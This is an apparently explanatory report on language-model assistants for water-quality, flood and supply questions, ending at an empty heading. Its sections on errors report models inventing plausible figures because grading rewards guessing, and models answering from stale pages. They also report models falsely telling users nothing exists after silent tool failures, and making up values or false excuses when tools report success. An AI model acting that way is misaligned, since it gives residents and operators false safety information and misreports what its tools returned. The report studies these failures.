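# Language-model assistants for water and flood questions: accuracy, checking and accountability

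## What are these assistants, and what are they asked about water?

Language-model assistants are computer programs that answer questions in ordinary conversation. Residents ask them whether tap water is safe, whether a river will flood and how long a water supply will last. Staff at water utilities ask them about policies, customer records and emergency procedures. The best-known assistants, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, are made for general use, but some utilities, universities and research institutes have set up their own for water.

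Each assistant is built on a large language model (LLM), which is trained on text and produces an answer piece by piece, each piece chosen as a likely continuation of the text so far. The assistant consists of the model and its instructions, documents and data connections. Two assistants can share a model but receive completely different information, and for water questions that difference often matters more than the choice of model.

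### From question to answer

Suppose someone types "Is my tap water safe today?" and gives no address.

Developers train the LLM itself on a huge collection of text written before a certain date, the training cut-off. Given the question, the model computes how probable each possible next piece of text is. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. No step consults a water test result. The answer resembles what people usually write in reply to such questions, perhaps that public supplies in most rich countries meet health standards. That is true for most people on most days, but it leaves out the "my" and "today" in the question, because the model does not have the user's address or any news from after its cut-off.

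The organization that runs the assistant places written instructions before the user's question, usually where the user can't see them. These instructions can supply today's date, limit the assistant to water topics, or make it ask for a zip code. They can also require a handover, which means passing the question to a person or an official page instead of generating an answer. Instructions can prevent a bad answer, but they add no facts beyond those written into them.

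Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gives the model documents to use in its answer. Software splits reports and web pages into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. It converts the question the same way, finds the passages with the closest numbers, and adds them to the model's input alongside the question. For the tap question, a good search would find the utility's latest annual water-quality report once it had a location. The answer can then name the utility and cite its lead and nitrate results, which date from last year.

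A tool call is a request that the model sends to another program. The model writes the name of a tool and its settings, for instance to search for notices at a given street address. Ordinary software runs the request and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then writes the reply. Web search in a general-purpose assistant works this way. Assistants normally get current information through tool calls, but they can get today's notices only if someone has connected a source that holds them. Even a correct result of "no notice in force" does not show that the water is safe, because utilities' feeds do not cover lead from a house's own pipes.

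*Water quality information dissemination at real-time in South Africa using language modelling* (2018) describes an early chatbot that sorted each question into one of several conversation states to choose a reply. When asked about drinking the water in Cape Town, it answered "It is safe to drink the water." The answer relied on a simplified table that listed the water as safe in Cape Town and unsafe in a fictional Escape Town. The conversation was the easy part to build, and Buck and Dulan (2026) found the same when they built an assistant for a utility in Washington State. They report in *Covington Water District Chat Bot* that getting access to live, clean data took far more effort than the AI layer.

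### Three settings

No water or flood body runs general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini, so a utility cannot correct what they tell its customers. It can only improve the pages they find. *CES Agenda 2026* (2026), from NAWC, the trade body for private water companies in the United States, includes training in how to write web content so that chatbots and AI search engines present water-quality reports and emergency procedures accurately. The City of Scottsdale, Arizona, instead opened an email address for residents' water questions, warning that not all the information in circulation is accurate or specific to Scottsdale. Washington, DC's *AI Pilot* answers questions about all city services, with a caution that some of the information may be wrong. No water body runs it, so for water questions it belongs with the general-purpose assistants.

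Agency assistants for residents are offered by or for a water utility, flood agency, river-basin body or public university. The utilities' own pages describe modest tools. The Beaumont-Cherry Valley Water District in California lists billing, service information, conservation tips and forms among the things its assistant helps with (BCVWD, *Meet Aqualina*). Lawrence, Kansas, added a chat assistant to its utility billing page on December 9, 2025, and planned a voice version for January (City of Lawrence, *Coming Soon*, 2025). The virtual assistant at American Water, an investor-owned company, handles account information and payments on weekdays from 7 a.m. to 7 p.m., while alerts appear on a separate interactive map (American Water, 2025). None of the three advertises its assistant as the place to learn whether the water is safe right now.

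Assistants for operators, the people who run treatment, supply or flood control, and for their office colleagues draw on more of a utility's records. At Covington Water District, which serves more than 50,000 people, staff can ask an assistant about live map data on meters and pipes, policy documents, billing history and county property records. The LLM classifies the request, conventional code writes the database query, and the LLM words the answer once the data has come back. Conventional code handles the query because, as Buck and Dulan warn, LLMs can write queries that look right but are wrong. The database connection is read-only. Live pressure and flow readings and a version for customers are listed as future steps. In the demonstration, a request for meters more than 20 years old returned 14 "installed before 2003", but the top-ranked one had an installation date of January 2010.

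*WaterCopilot* (Vickneswaran, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) describes a British system, the ACQUIRE AI Assistant, which drafts action plans for contamination events. It applies RAG to years of incident reports from the Drinking Water Inspectorate, the regulator for England and Wales. The assistant's developers tried it in a utility control room, where inexperienced staff used it as a guide and experts used it to check their first response.

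How common these assistants are depends on what one counts. *DC Water's Journey to Gen AI* (Bornhofen, 2024) describes a training session in May 2023 that introduced ChatGPT to about 18% of the workforce at the utility in the US capital. By September 2026, nearly 70% of DC Water's employees were using AI tools for repetitive administrative work, such as finding forms and summarizing long documents, according to *An AI series* (2026) from the American Water Works Association (AWWA). Yet WaterWorld's *The State of Asset Management in Water & Wastewater* (2026), a survey of 100 professionals, put the share of utilities using AI at scale at 2%. Both figures can be right, because employees may summarize reports with an office tool at a utility that doesn't let software answer the public about contamination. AWWA's *Infrastructure replacement, financing remain top challenges for water industry*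 (2026) reported that in another industry survey, run in late 2025, 56% expected some benefit from generative AI and 49% had no policy on its use. Utilities in 2026 probably use assistants mostly for bills and paperwork.

### The Arizona Water Chatbot

Researchers at Arizona State University (ASU) developed the Arizona Water Chatbot, or Waterbot, in 2023 to inform residents about water management, conservation and drought. It was also meant to help the governor's office and other agencies reach the public, according to the Arizona Water Innovation Initiative's *Using the Arizona Water Chatbot*. Muthyala, Lauer and colleagues coded the original on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model far weaker than current ones, and then rebuilt the bot on two ready-made OpenAI platforms for comparison (*Demystifying Chatbot Creation*, 2025). Custom code gave them more control over data and replies, but the platforms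 were cheaper and faster to set up.

The bot uses RAG. Its developers loaded it with the text of every federal water adjudication involving Arizona's Indigenous peoples, tribal reports on water, water information from every city and town with an available plan, and material from the state's Department of Water Resources. Stephen Carradini, who led its development, told the Arizona Water Innovation Initiative (2025) that the bot searches these sources first and that his team had spent extra time on safety checks against wrong answers. The sources do not change from day to day, which makes them unsuitable for the tap question but suitable for the questions that Claire Lauer, the project's user-experience lead, expected from residents: where the water comes from, how it is made safe to drink, whether it will run out, and why it tastes the way it does.

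Arizona State University reports that residents took part in every stage of developing and testing its *Arizona Water Chatbot*. The team tried the bot at a public water festival in April 2024. Later that year, Lauer ran user tests at the Colorado River Water Users Association conference in Las Vegas (Arizona Water Innovation Initiative, 2025), though that event draws water managers and policymakers more than ordinary households. User tests show whether people can use a tool and like it, but they are weak evidence that its answers are correct. The chatbot's front page carries a "research preview" label and a warning about inaccurate information.

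Whether the chatbot still runs is less clear than it should be for a public information service. Gross (2025), in *Environmentalists say they're cautious to adopt AI into their work*, found it in use under the name "Blue" in June 2025. The lab's project entry, Arizona State University's *Arizona Water Chatbot*, dates the project 2023 to 2025. But *Currents of Inquiry*, by Shao, Carradini and colleagues, mentions versions from after July 2025 that collect user feedback and keep better logs of the sources retrieved, and the Arizona Water Innovation Initiative's *Impact Water* page still featured the bot in April 2026. So ASU had not publicly retired it by then, but the listing doesn't prove that the site still answers questions.

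### WaterCopilot in the Limpopo basin

Unlike the Arizona design, WaterCopilot connects to current measurements. The International Water Management Institute (IWMI) and Microsoft Research developed it for the Limpopo River basin, which Botswana, Mozambique, South Africa and Zimbabwe share. Its intended users are water managers, policymakers and researchers.

Suppose a manager asks how much rain fell at one station last week. Coordinating software, which Vickneswaran and colleagues call the agent, fetches descriptions of the available tools and passes them to the LLM with the question. The LLM outputs either a direct reply or the name of a tool with its settings (the type of data, the station and the period). If a setting is missing, the assistant prompts the user for it. One set of tools queries IWMI's and its partners' databases for rainfall, river flow, reservoir levels and alerts on environmental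 flows, the minimum flows that keep a river's ecology healthy. The result goes back to the LLM, which can average or compare the numbers and writes an answer that cites the source.

A second tool handles policy questions by searching PDF reports. The developers split the reports into chunks, embedded them, and labeled each chunk with its title, date and document type. The tool embeds the user's question with the same model, narrows the search by those labels and returns the closest passages.

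The document pipeline cannot extract content from tables or images, and technical reports put many of their numbers in tables. Some of the "real-time" data comes from spreadsheet-style files, so it is only as current as the last update. The system scored about 0.80 out of 1 on the developers' own 30 test questions, with an LLM grading the answers.

### What people ask, and who holds the answer

The Arizona project also surveyed 270 people, inviting each to pose three questions about water in the state. *Arizona Water Survey Report* (Lauer, Storey and Ravichandran, 2024) sorts the resulting 632 questions into 13 categories. The largest was quality and safety, with 151 questions. About 44% of all the questions had a tone of concern or fear. The sample was 93% urban and heavy with people under 25, so these shares will not hold for Arizona as a whole, let alone for a town on a flood plain.

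Questions typed into the bot itself seem hastier. Shao and colleagues analyzed 2,978 English-language queries, which averaged 11 words, while the replies averaged 103. Only about 3% were "why" questions. Most were "what" questions, yes/no questions or fragments that only named a topic. Users can easily leave out the place and date in such short questions.

Questions about water fall into four kinds, based on how quickly the true answer changes and who has it. This grouping is more useful than grouping by subject, which does not show how hard a question is for an assistant.

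| Kind of question | Water quality | Flood | Water availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | Why does tap water smell of chlorine? | How does a flood watch differ from a flood warning? | Where does Phoenix get its water? |
| Local measured values | How much lead did my utility find last year? | What is the highest level on record at my nearest gauge? | How far did our reservoir drop last summer? |
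| Present conditions | Is a boil-water notice in force on my street? | Is the river above flood stage now? | How full is the reservoir today? |
| Advice on what to do | Can I use tap water for the baby's bottle tonight? | Should we leave before dark? | Should I stop watering the garden this week? |

General facts are plentiful in training text, and a good model often needs nothing else. Everything below that row depends on a particular record.

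In the United States, the record of measured water quality is the annual water-quality report, formally called the Consumer Confidence Report. Water Online's *Consumer Outreach Resources* explains that federal rules require this report. It covers a whole system over a past year. The record of the supply's current state is the boil-water notice, which a utility or health authority issues when it suspects contamination and lifts once tests find none. A notice may last only a day or two.

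Gauges measure a river's current level, and those in the US Geological Survey's network typically take a reading every 15 minutes. The National Weather Service forecasts what the river will do next. It issues a flood watch when conditions favor flooding and a flood warning when flooding is happening or about to happen.

Information on water availability is more scattered. Reservoir managers publish storage levels, often daily, and drought bulletins usually appear weekly or monthly. In Arizona, the Kyl Center for Water Policy's *About My Water* gathers public data on local providers, groundwater and water sources. A utility may post restrictions on water use on an ordinary web page. The City of Virginia Beach's *Water Quality Information Resources* page lists contacts for questions about the annual report alongside a request to save water during the current drought. Software that searches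 a saved copy of such a page months later will find both, but the contacts will probably still be correct and the drought request will probably be out of date.

There is no record made specifically for checking advice. An official notice normally includes instructions, such as how long to boil water, but the right course also depends on the circumstances of the person asking, who may have a newborn, a car that may not start, or a private well that no utility tests. "Is my tap water safe today?" is worded like a question about a general fact, but the answer depends on current conditions, and the person asking usually wants advice about whether to drink the water.

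## Why do assistants give wrong figures about water?

An assistant that has not retrieved a published figure may make up a plausible one. For example, if a resident asks how much lead the local utility found last year, the assistant may reply "4.2 parts per billion" without having seen the utility's published result. The invented figure is hard to spot because annual reports contain many numbers like it. An assistant can also give a real figure that belongs to another supplier, another unit or an earlier rule. These errors are harder to catch because a search for the number will turn up a reputable source.

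### Numbers with nothing behind them

During training, a model sees many water-quality reports and learns what lead results tend to look like. It may have seen a particular town's report once or never, so it can produce a plausible figure with very little information about the actual one. A hallucination is a statement presented as fact that neither the model's sources nor the world supports. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces hallucinations to a classification problem. If a model cannot tell true statements of some kind from false ones, ordinary statistical learning will lead it to produce some false ones.

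That explains the error, but not why the model gives a figure instead of answering "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues attribute this to the way developers grade models. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right would average 0.1 points by guessing and zero by abstaining, so it should always guess. If each wrong answer lost three points, the same guess would average 0.1 − (3 × 0.9) = −2.6 points, and guessing would score higher than abstaining only above 75% confidence. Kalai and colleagues therefore want to change the scoring of the main benchmarks instead of adding more hallucination tests. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes a second pressure, which comes from training models on human ratings. Raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one.

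*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) rejects the incentive explanation. It argues that a model can only generate text, so it isn't choosing to guess over staying silent, and that incentives change only the style. The point about generation is sound, but "I don't have that report" is also text, and training can make it more likely. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes training that gave models some reward for "I don't know". Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without severely degrading performance, particularly in larger models. So developers can train away part of the guessing, though the model will answer fewer questions. This training can't supply a figure the model was never given, such as the town's lead result.

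### The wrong supplier

A postal address does not always identify the water supplier. Two houses with the same city name may have different suppliers, and some people never see a water bill. Guidance from Utah DEQ, the state's environmental department, tells residents to find their supplier on the bill or, if they can't, to ask their housing management or homeowners' association. An assistant that knows only "I live in Springfield" may not have enough information to identify the supplier.

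Retrieval can introduce errors by returning a passage from the wrong utility's report. Neighboring utilities' annual reports share much of the same standard wording, so their embeddings are close together. The utility's name may appear only on the cover, several pages before the table with the test result for lead. Once software has split the report into passages, the passage with the result may no longer include the name. The assistant may then quote and cite a real result from a neighboring town's report.

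### The wrong unit

Water regulators express the same concentration in different units. For dilute solutions in water, one milligram per liter (mg/L) is one part per million, one microgram per liter (µg/L) is one part per billion, and one nanogram per liter is one part per trillion. The United States limits two of the persistent fluorinated chemicals known as PFAS to 4 parts per trillion each. The Drinking Water Inspectorate's *Chief Inspector’s Annual Report 2025 England* gives the English guidance value as 0.1 µg/L. That is 100 parts per trillion, 25 times the American figure, but a reader who ignores the units will conclude that England is stricter.

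Operators can do more damage with a unit error, because they act on the number. Suppose one asks how much chemical to feed for a dose of 2 mg/L at a flow of 5 million US gallons a day. A US gallon of water weighs 8.34 lb, so a million gallons weigh 8.34 million lb, and one part per million of that is 8.34 lb. The daily feed is

2 × 5 × 8.34 = 83.4 lb.

If the assistant reads a flow of 5 million gallons a day as 5 million liters, it multiplies 5 million liters by 2 mg/L and gets 10 kg, or about 22 lb. The arithmetic is correct, but the answer is about a quarter of what the plant needs. Added to the real flow, 22 lb gives a dose of about 0.53 mg/L, which may leave microbes alive if the chemical is a disinfectant. The opposite mistake, treating liters as gallons, gives a dose of about 7.6 mg/L. On a log sheet, the two units may differ by only one letter (MGD and MLD).

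The same calculation can lead to another error, because the 83.4 lb is pure chemical. If the plant buys a solution that is 12.5% active chemical by weight, it needs about 667 lb of product. An assistant can correctly give either number, but an operator who expected the other will set the pump wrong.

### The wrong kind of limit

A resident whose tap test shows 12 µg/L of lead might reasonably ask whether that is over the limit, but "limit" can mean several things.

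In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) first sets a maximum contaminant level goal, an unenforceable level at which it expects no harm to health, with a margin of safety. For most contaminants, it then sets an enforceable maximum contaminant level as close to the goal as cost and treatment technology allow. Lead has no maximum contaminant level. EPA's *Basic Information about Lead in Drinking Water* explains that most lead in drinking water comes from corroding pipes and fittings, often the customer's own, so EPA requires utilities to control corrosion and uses an "action level" to decide when they must do more. The World Health Organization (WHO) publishes guideline values that countries can use in setting their own standards, and the European Union sets "parametric values" that its member states must meet.

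| Lead value | µg/L | Status in late 2026 | Is 12 µg/L above it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US action level | 15 | Applies until November 1, 2027 | No |
| New US action level | 10 | Utilities must comply from November 1, 2027 | Yes |
| US health goal | 0 | Current, not enforceable | Yes |
| UK standard | 10 | In force since the end of 2013 | Yes |
| EU parametric value | 10 | Applies until January 12, 2036, then 5 | Yes |
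| WHO guideline value | 10 | Provisional | Yes |

An assistant can easily get the first two rows wrong even when it has the text of the law. eCFR's *General requirements and action level*, the online text of the US regulation, gives an action level of 0.010 mg/L (10 µg/L) and an effective date of December 30, 2024. An assistant that retrieved only those lines would tell the resident that 12 is already over the action level. But another paragraph keeps utilities on the older lead provisions, as they stood in July 2020, until November 1, 2027, and EPA's own page, updated in June 2026, still gives 15 parts per billion. The 2027 date could still change, because a federal court was due to hear the water utilities' challenge to the new rule on September 30, according to NRDC's *Groups Head to Court to Defend Lead Pipe Rule* (2026).

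The correct limit for lead in drinking water also depends on the date in Europe and Britain. EU countries may act early, and Germany will apply 5 µg/L from January 2028, according to *How to comply with new EU law on lead in drinking water*, a page from the pipe manufacturer Wavin. Water Industry Journal's *Lead exposure in the UK* reports that the Drinking Water Inspectorate wants the UK government to consider 5 µg/L, which Scotland plans to adopt by 2036. WHO replaced its 2022 guidelines with a new edition in June 2026 (Water Online, 2026), but its list of the main changes does not include a new lead value.

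A result of 12 µg/L passes only in the first row, and the threshold in that row does not show whether one household's water is safe. Utilities sample taps in homes that are likely to have lead plumbing, sort the results from lowest to highest, and take the 90th percentile. With ten samples, that is the ninth result. Suppose the results are 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 12 and 40 µg/L. The 90th percentile is 12, so the utility has not exceeded the action level, even though one family's kitchen tap has 40 µg/L. From November 2027, the same ten results would put the utility over the action level.

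After an exceedance, EPA requires the utility to improve corrosion control that isn't already fully optimized, tell the public about lead, and replace the parts of lead service lines that the utility controls. Even a household with 1 µg/L gets a leaflet about lead. These system-wide duties make sense because the percentile shows whether the water is dissolving pipes across the town, though it can't show how much lead a particular child is drinking.

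WHO's 10 µg/L is not a safe dose either. WHO's *Guidelines for drinking-water quality* (2022) calls it "no longer a health-based guideline value", because experts had found no threshold below which lead's main effects disappear. WHO kept the figure because it is extremely difficult to reach a lower level through treatment at the waterworks. An assistant that replaces the American value with WHO's changes the resident's verdict from "below" to "above", but it still isn't comparing the result with a health threshold.

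### The superseded rule

An assistant can find an unusual number of outdated and premature answers about the US limits on PFAS. In 2016 EPA issued a non-binding health advisory of 70 parts per trillion for two of the chemicals, PFOA and PFOS, combined, and many older documents still give that figure. In April 2024 EPA replaced the advisory with a legally binding rule. The rule limits PFOA and PFOS to 4 parts per trillion each, and PFHxS, PFNA and HFPO-DA to 10 each (Jones, 2026, *EPA Rollback Plan for PFAS Drinking Water Standards*). Certain mixtures, including ones with a sixth chemical, PFBS, must stay within a combined index.

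In May 2025, EPA announced that it would keep the limits for PFOA and PFOS, give utilities two more years to meet them, and rescind the rest of its PFAS limits. The announcement did not itself repeal any limits, but some headlines described it as a repeal. The summary on one repost of a news article by Quinn states that EPA "has rescinded rules for four other PFAS chemicals", while the article itself states that the agency "will rescind" them. An assistant that retrieved the summary would report a repeal that had not happened.

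According to Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *PFAS in Drinking Water*, EPA asked a federal appeals court in September 2025 to strike down the contested rules for the four chemicals. The court refused in January 2026, and in March it refused to put that part of the case on hold. EPA formally proposed both changes on May 18, took comments until July 20, and returned to court for oral argument on September 18. In October, EPA's *Proposed PFOA and PFOS Compliance Extension Rule* (2026) still described the extension as a proposal. Neither change was final as of November 21, according to Jones.

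Every part of EPA's 2024 rule was still in force in late November 2026. According to Pillsbury, a law firm, the compliance date was April 26, 2029, and EPA had proposed moving it to April 26, 2031. Choosing the newest document normally helps software avoid outdated information, but here it can lead to wrong answers because the newest documents describe proposed changes to the 2024 rule.

An assistant that uses the right version of the rule can still make mistakes. A utility with 6 parts per trillion of PFOA in 2026 is above the limit but not yet in breach, because the compliance date has not arrived. Under the proposal described in Bloomberg Government's *EPA Plan Would Revoke Limits on Four PFAS in Drinking Water*, systems above 12 parts per trillion would have to bring that level down to qualify for the extra two years. An assistant skimming the article could easily present this condition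 as a new, looser limit.

### The misread table

Water limits are usually published in tables, with qualifications in the notes. The EU's drinking-water directive (2020) lists a limit of 5 µg/L for lead in the main column, but the note beside it sets the limit at 10 µg/L until January 12, 2036. Software that keeps the row and drops the note presents the stricter limit as in force more than nine years early. Another row for lead, in a later part of the same annex, gives 10 µg/L for a different purpose, assessing risks from pipes inside buildings, and a search for "lead" can return either row.

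Assistants can also give wrong figures when software splits or misreads a source document. The directive's boron row gives a limit of 1.5 mg/L, and its note allows 2.4 mg/L where desalinated water predominates or local geology could lead to high boron levels. In one PDF copy, a page break separates the 2.4 limit from these conditions. If retrieval software splits the file by page, the model gets both limits without the conditions for choosing between them. The directive also writes decimals with commas, so cadmium's limit appears as "5,0". A program that discards the comma as a thousands separator will report 50, ten times too high.

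That copy is on legislation.gov.uk, the British government's site for UK law. It is there for cross-reference, and the site stopped adding amendments to EU directives at the end of 2020. A search for the UK lead limit can return it because it has a UK web address, even though the text is EU law.

### The true figure and the wrong conclusion

The reply "Your result of 12 is below the EPA action level of 15, so your water is safe" gives both numbers correctly, but its conclusion does not follow, for the reasons above. A parent mixing formula could act on it, and EPA estimates that infants fed mostly on formula can get 40% to 60% of their lead exposure from drinking water. A better reply would treat the result as a reason to reduce exposure and suggest using a filter certified for lead, drinking and cooking with cold water only, and asking the utility whether the service line is lead. The assistant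 should also ask how the resident took the sample, because water that has stood in the pipes overnight typically contains more lead than water from a tap that has been running. Depending on the answer, 12 could be near the worst this tap delivers or well below it.

Assistants can also give a correct figure for one hazard with the remedy for another, such as a correct figure for lead with advice to boil the water. Boiling is the standard advice when a utility suspects microbes, but it does not remove lead.

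An accurate average can also mislead. The Drinking Water Inspectorate found that 99.97% of tests on public supplies in England met the standards in 2025. That figure is a fair summary for England as a whole, but it is almost no use to someone in an old house with lead pipes. Of 14,122 samples tested for lead, 60 failed, about 15 times the overall failure rate, and the highest result was 562 µg/L.

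Mistakes about water availability usually involve what a percentage is measured against. For example, a reservoir that can hold 100 billion gallons, normally holds 50 billion at this time of year, and now holds 45 billion is 45% full and at 90% of its seasonal average. A bulletin may print both figures side by side. If an assistant reports that "the reservoir is at 90%", most people will think it is nearly full. In late spring, people can make the opposite mistake, because a reservoir that is 80% full may be well below normal for the season.

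The error grows when someone asks how long the water will last. Suppose a city draws 100 million gallons a day from this reservoir. An assistant that mistakes 90% for the share of capacity starts from 90 billion gallons and answers 900 days. The real volume is 45 billion gallons, which would last 450 days. If 10 billion of those gallons lie below the lowest outlet, where the city can't reach them without extra pumps, the supply would last only 350 days. These calculations ignore rain, evaporation and other users, so they aren't forecasts.

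### Which of these errors do stronger models remove?

Large models' biggest advantage over small ones is in calculation. *Evaluating Hydro-Science and Engineering Knowledge of Large Language Models* (Hu, Shan and colleagues, 2025) compared small open models with large commercial ones on water-engineering questions in Chinese. The large models averaged 0.78 accuracy on reasoning and calculation, against 0.50 for the small ones, but were only 0.09 ahead on industry standards. Hu and colleagues attribute this smaller lead to rules that change often and appear too rarely in training text. The models they tested are now out of date, and current ones make fewer errors of every kind, but a model still cannot work out by reasoning when a legislature or agency last changed a number.

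A leading model in late 2026 will multiply 2 by 5 by 8.34 correctly and convert micrograms per liter to parts per trillion. It can also explain the difference between an action level and a health goal if asked, and it is much less likely than the models of 2023 to treat a result of 12 against an action level of 15 as proof that the water is safe. Many models also read tables better because they can now look at an image of the page instead of jumbled extracted text, but this helps only if the page they receive includes the table's notes.

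An assistant may guess a believable figure, such as 4.2 parts per billion. Training can reduce guessing, but as long as developers grade models only on right answers, a more capable model may invent even more believable numbers.

The remaining errors come from information the model never received, such as which company supplies the house, which version of a rule is in force this month, how the resident took the sample, or how much water the reservoir holds today. A stronger model helps here only because it is more likely to notice that something is missing and ask for it. If an operator types "flow is 5 million a day", the model can't determine by reasoning whether that means gallons or liters, so it should ask.

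## What happens when an assistant cannot see current conditions?

An assistant that cannot see current conditions can give false reassurance, saying or implying that there is no hazard while an official notice is in force. It can also raise a false alarm by warning of a hazard when no notice is in force.

These errors have four causes. The assistant may have no live data, or it may answer from an old copy of a web page. Its data feed may have failed without reporting an error. It may also mistake a test message or an expired one for an active warning.

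### Why a missing alert goes unnoticed

The text a model receives determines how likely it is to give each answer. Suppose two October afternoons in Tucson have the same temperature and cloud cover, but a flash flood warning is in force on only one of them. An assistant without an alert feed passes identical text to the model on both days. If the model has a 40% chance of replying that there is nothing to worry about, it has that chance on both days, even though the reply is correct only on the day without a warning. Developers can instruct the model to be more cautious and reduce the chance to 10%, but it will then also worry people on more days when there is no warning. To distinguish the two days, the model needs information that differs between them, such as the warning itself.

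Local weather sometimes gives a clue to current conditions, since heavy rain makes a flood more likely. But local readings do not include rain that falls far upstream, and contaminated tap water often looks normal.

The model could also reply "I can't see official alerts", which is true on both days. To do so, it has to detect that it lacks access to them. A failed request usually produces an error message that the model can read, but an unconnected feed produces nothing.

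### A replay of real alerts

*False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* (Fadurudeen, 2026) measured how often language models give false reassurance about severe weather. The study followed an incident in Tucson, Arizona, where Fadurudeen was testing Stormwise, an assistant he had built to help people prepare for severe weather, during a live flash flood warning. For comparison, he ran a version that was given only the season and current conditions. It stated that there were no active alerts, when the National Weather Service had issued two.

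He then logged real alerts and current weather every 10 minutes for 61 US cities from October 19 to 23, 2026. He used these logs to build 117 cases that he could rerun without any live service: 69 with an alert in force, 32 quiet US cases as controls, and 16 in cities abroad that the National Weather Service does not cover. He ran every case through five versions of the assistant, all using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6.

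| Version | Sees real alerts? | Instructions | False reassurance | Any alarm on quiet cases | Moderate or higher alarm on quiet cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production system | Yes | Full | 0 of 66 | 0 of 32 | 0 of 32 |
| Alerts only | Yes | Neutral | 0 of 69 | 28 of 32 | 1 of 32 |
| Blind | No | Neutral | 26 of 69 | 31 of 32 | 15 of 32 |
| Blind with disclosure | No | Neutral, plus an order to admit that it can't see alerts | 31 of 69 | 32 of 32 | 15 of 32 |
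| Plain question | No | None | 0 of 69 | Not measured | Not measured |

The plain version's zero means little because that version gave no advice; each time, it asked what the user was preparing for. The production system has only 66 answers because three calls failed, apparently when long replies hit a length limit.

Fadurudeen labeled all 342 answers to the alert cases by hand, with the version names hidden. He counted an answer as false reassurance only if it denied an alert or a hazard. None flatly denied an alert, as the Tucson answer had, but 57 described calm conditions or reported no immediate threat. Of the blind version's 69 answers, 26 (37.7%) were of this kind, another seven downplayed the alert, 19 dealt with the wrong hazard, and only 17 handled the right one properly.

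Telling the model that could not see current conditions to disclose this limitation did not reduce false reassurance. The model disclosed it in 12 answers, but 31 answers still gave false reassurance, compared with 26 without the instruction, an increase that could easily be chance (p = 0.40). Fadurudeen contrasts this with an earlier benchmark in which a similar instruction cut false claims of success from 22.8% to 9.3%. In that benchmark the models' tools had visibly failed, while here the models received no sign of a failure.

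Giving the model real alerts removed the false reassurance but not the false alarms. With alerts and a neutral prompt, the model still rated 28 of 32 quiet cases (87.5%) above "none", though almost all of these were only "minor". The production prompt contained a sentence telling the model to say plainly when there are no alerts and not to invent urgency. Adding that sentence to the neutral prompt cut the false alarms from 28 to 10. Removing it from the production prompt raised them only from zero to one, so other parts of that prompt must also have helped.

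The production system's perfect score should be treated with some caution because the only rater, Fadurudeen, had built the system. He first used a yes-or-no label and marked six of its 66 answers (9.1%) as false reassurance. He then reread them, decided that none denied the alert or hazard, and wrote a seven-category scheme, which brought the figure to zero. Under the final labels, three production answers still downplay the alert and four address the wrong hazard, and a household could act wrongly on any of those seven. But even 9.1% would be far below the blind version's rate, and a looser definition would raise that rate too.

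Only 13 of the study's cases involved floods, nine of them minor, and no alert of any kind reached the "extreme" level. The logging computer was asleep for 77% of the period, so the data probably miss many short flash flood warnings. A newer model may be more reliable than the one tested at disclosing that it lacks current information, but it still can't report an alert it never receives.

The disclosure instruction had appeared to cut false reassurance from 21.7% to 5.8%, as measured by an automated keyword check. But the check detected only four of the 57 cases that Fadurudeen found by reading, which is a good reason to distrust similar figures that nobody has checked by hand.

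### Old pages

Web search may not supply current conditions, because a result can be days or months old and the model often sees only a short extract from the page. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, tested search assistants on 225 facts that had changed since the models' training. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, using its normal web search, answered without opening a page 53.6% of the time. In one case it confirmed that PayPal's chief executive was someone the company had replaced five months earlier, and cited PayPal's own site.

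Seven model configurations were given the same search results. Overall, 6.4% of answers were outdated when the model opened no page, compared with 1.3% when it cited a page it had opened. Harder questions could explain part of that gap. But reading the page also matters, because one model's errors fell from 14 to zero when Walters and colleagues put the right page into the prompt for 50 sports claims.

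Reading a document helps an assistant only if the document is current. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 changes in medicine, law, software and platform policy, and gave models genuine documents from before each change. Given a single old document and no instruction to trust it, a Llama model abandoned 30% of the answers it had got right without the document, and a Qwen model abandoned 37%. These are older open models, but in a separate stress test OpenAI's GPT-5.5 abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers.

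Dates alone helped only modestly, but the larger models almost always switched to the new answer if the text said when the old guidance stopped applying. Models probably do worse on questions about today's water notices, because they have no correct answer of their own.

### Feeds that fail silently

*Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) defines a silent failure as a tool call that appears to succeed but returns information unfit for the task, without adequately disclosing the problem. For example, a service may return only the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, and the assistant may then present them as the full set. A list of flood warnings cut short like this could leave out the user's river.

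An empty list is especially hard to interpret because it can mean either that nothing matched the request or that the server did not recognize a term in it. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) searched a commercial people directory for the job level "vp" and got 28,417 results. A search for "vice_president" returned zero, with no error. Similarly, if a water utility files notices under zone codes, an assistant that searches for "Elm Street" could get an empty list and wrongly report that no notice is in force.

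Li and colleagues tested twelve models on services with this flaw. In 41% of the 94 runs that ended with an empty result, the model wrongly reported to the user that nothing existed. The models detected the problem in 12% of these runs and never repaired it. Some services also ignored a filter they could not read and returned everything. If a notice search dropped the street name in this way, the user would get a false alarm about a burst main across town.

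Models do much better when a tool reports its failure. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested an older Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with unusable results from invented company systems. Under a typical set of instructions, the model never made up a value or a false excuse when the tool reported an error. When the tool reported "ok" but the value was unusable, the model made up a value or a false excuse in up to 45.3% of cases, depending on the fault. The rate was 18.6% for outdated or expired data and 8.1% for empty results.

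A second model checking the first has the same difficulty because it receives the same empty list. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026), about 70% of answers stayed wrong when an LLM judged the results without independent evidence, even when it could block them. None of these experiments used real water notices, so the rates for those may differ.

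### Tests and expired warnings

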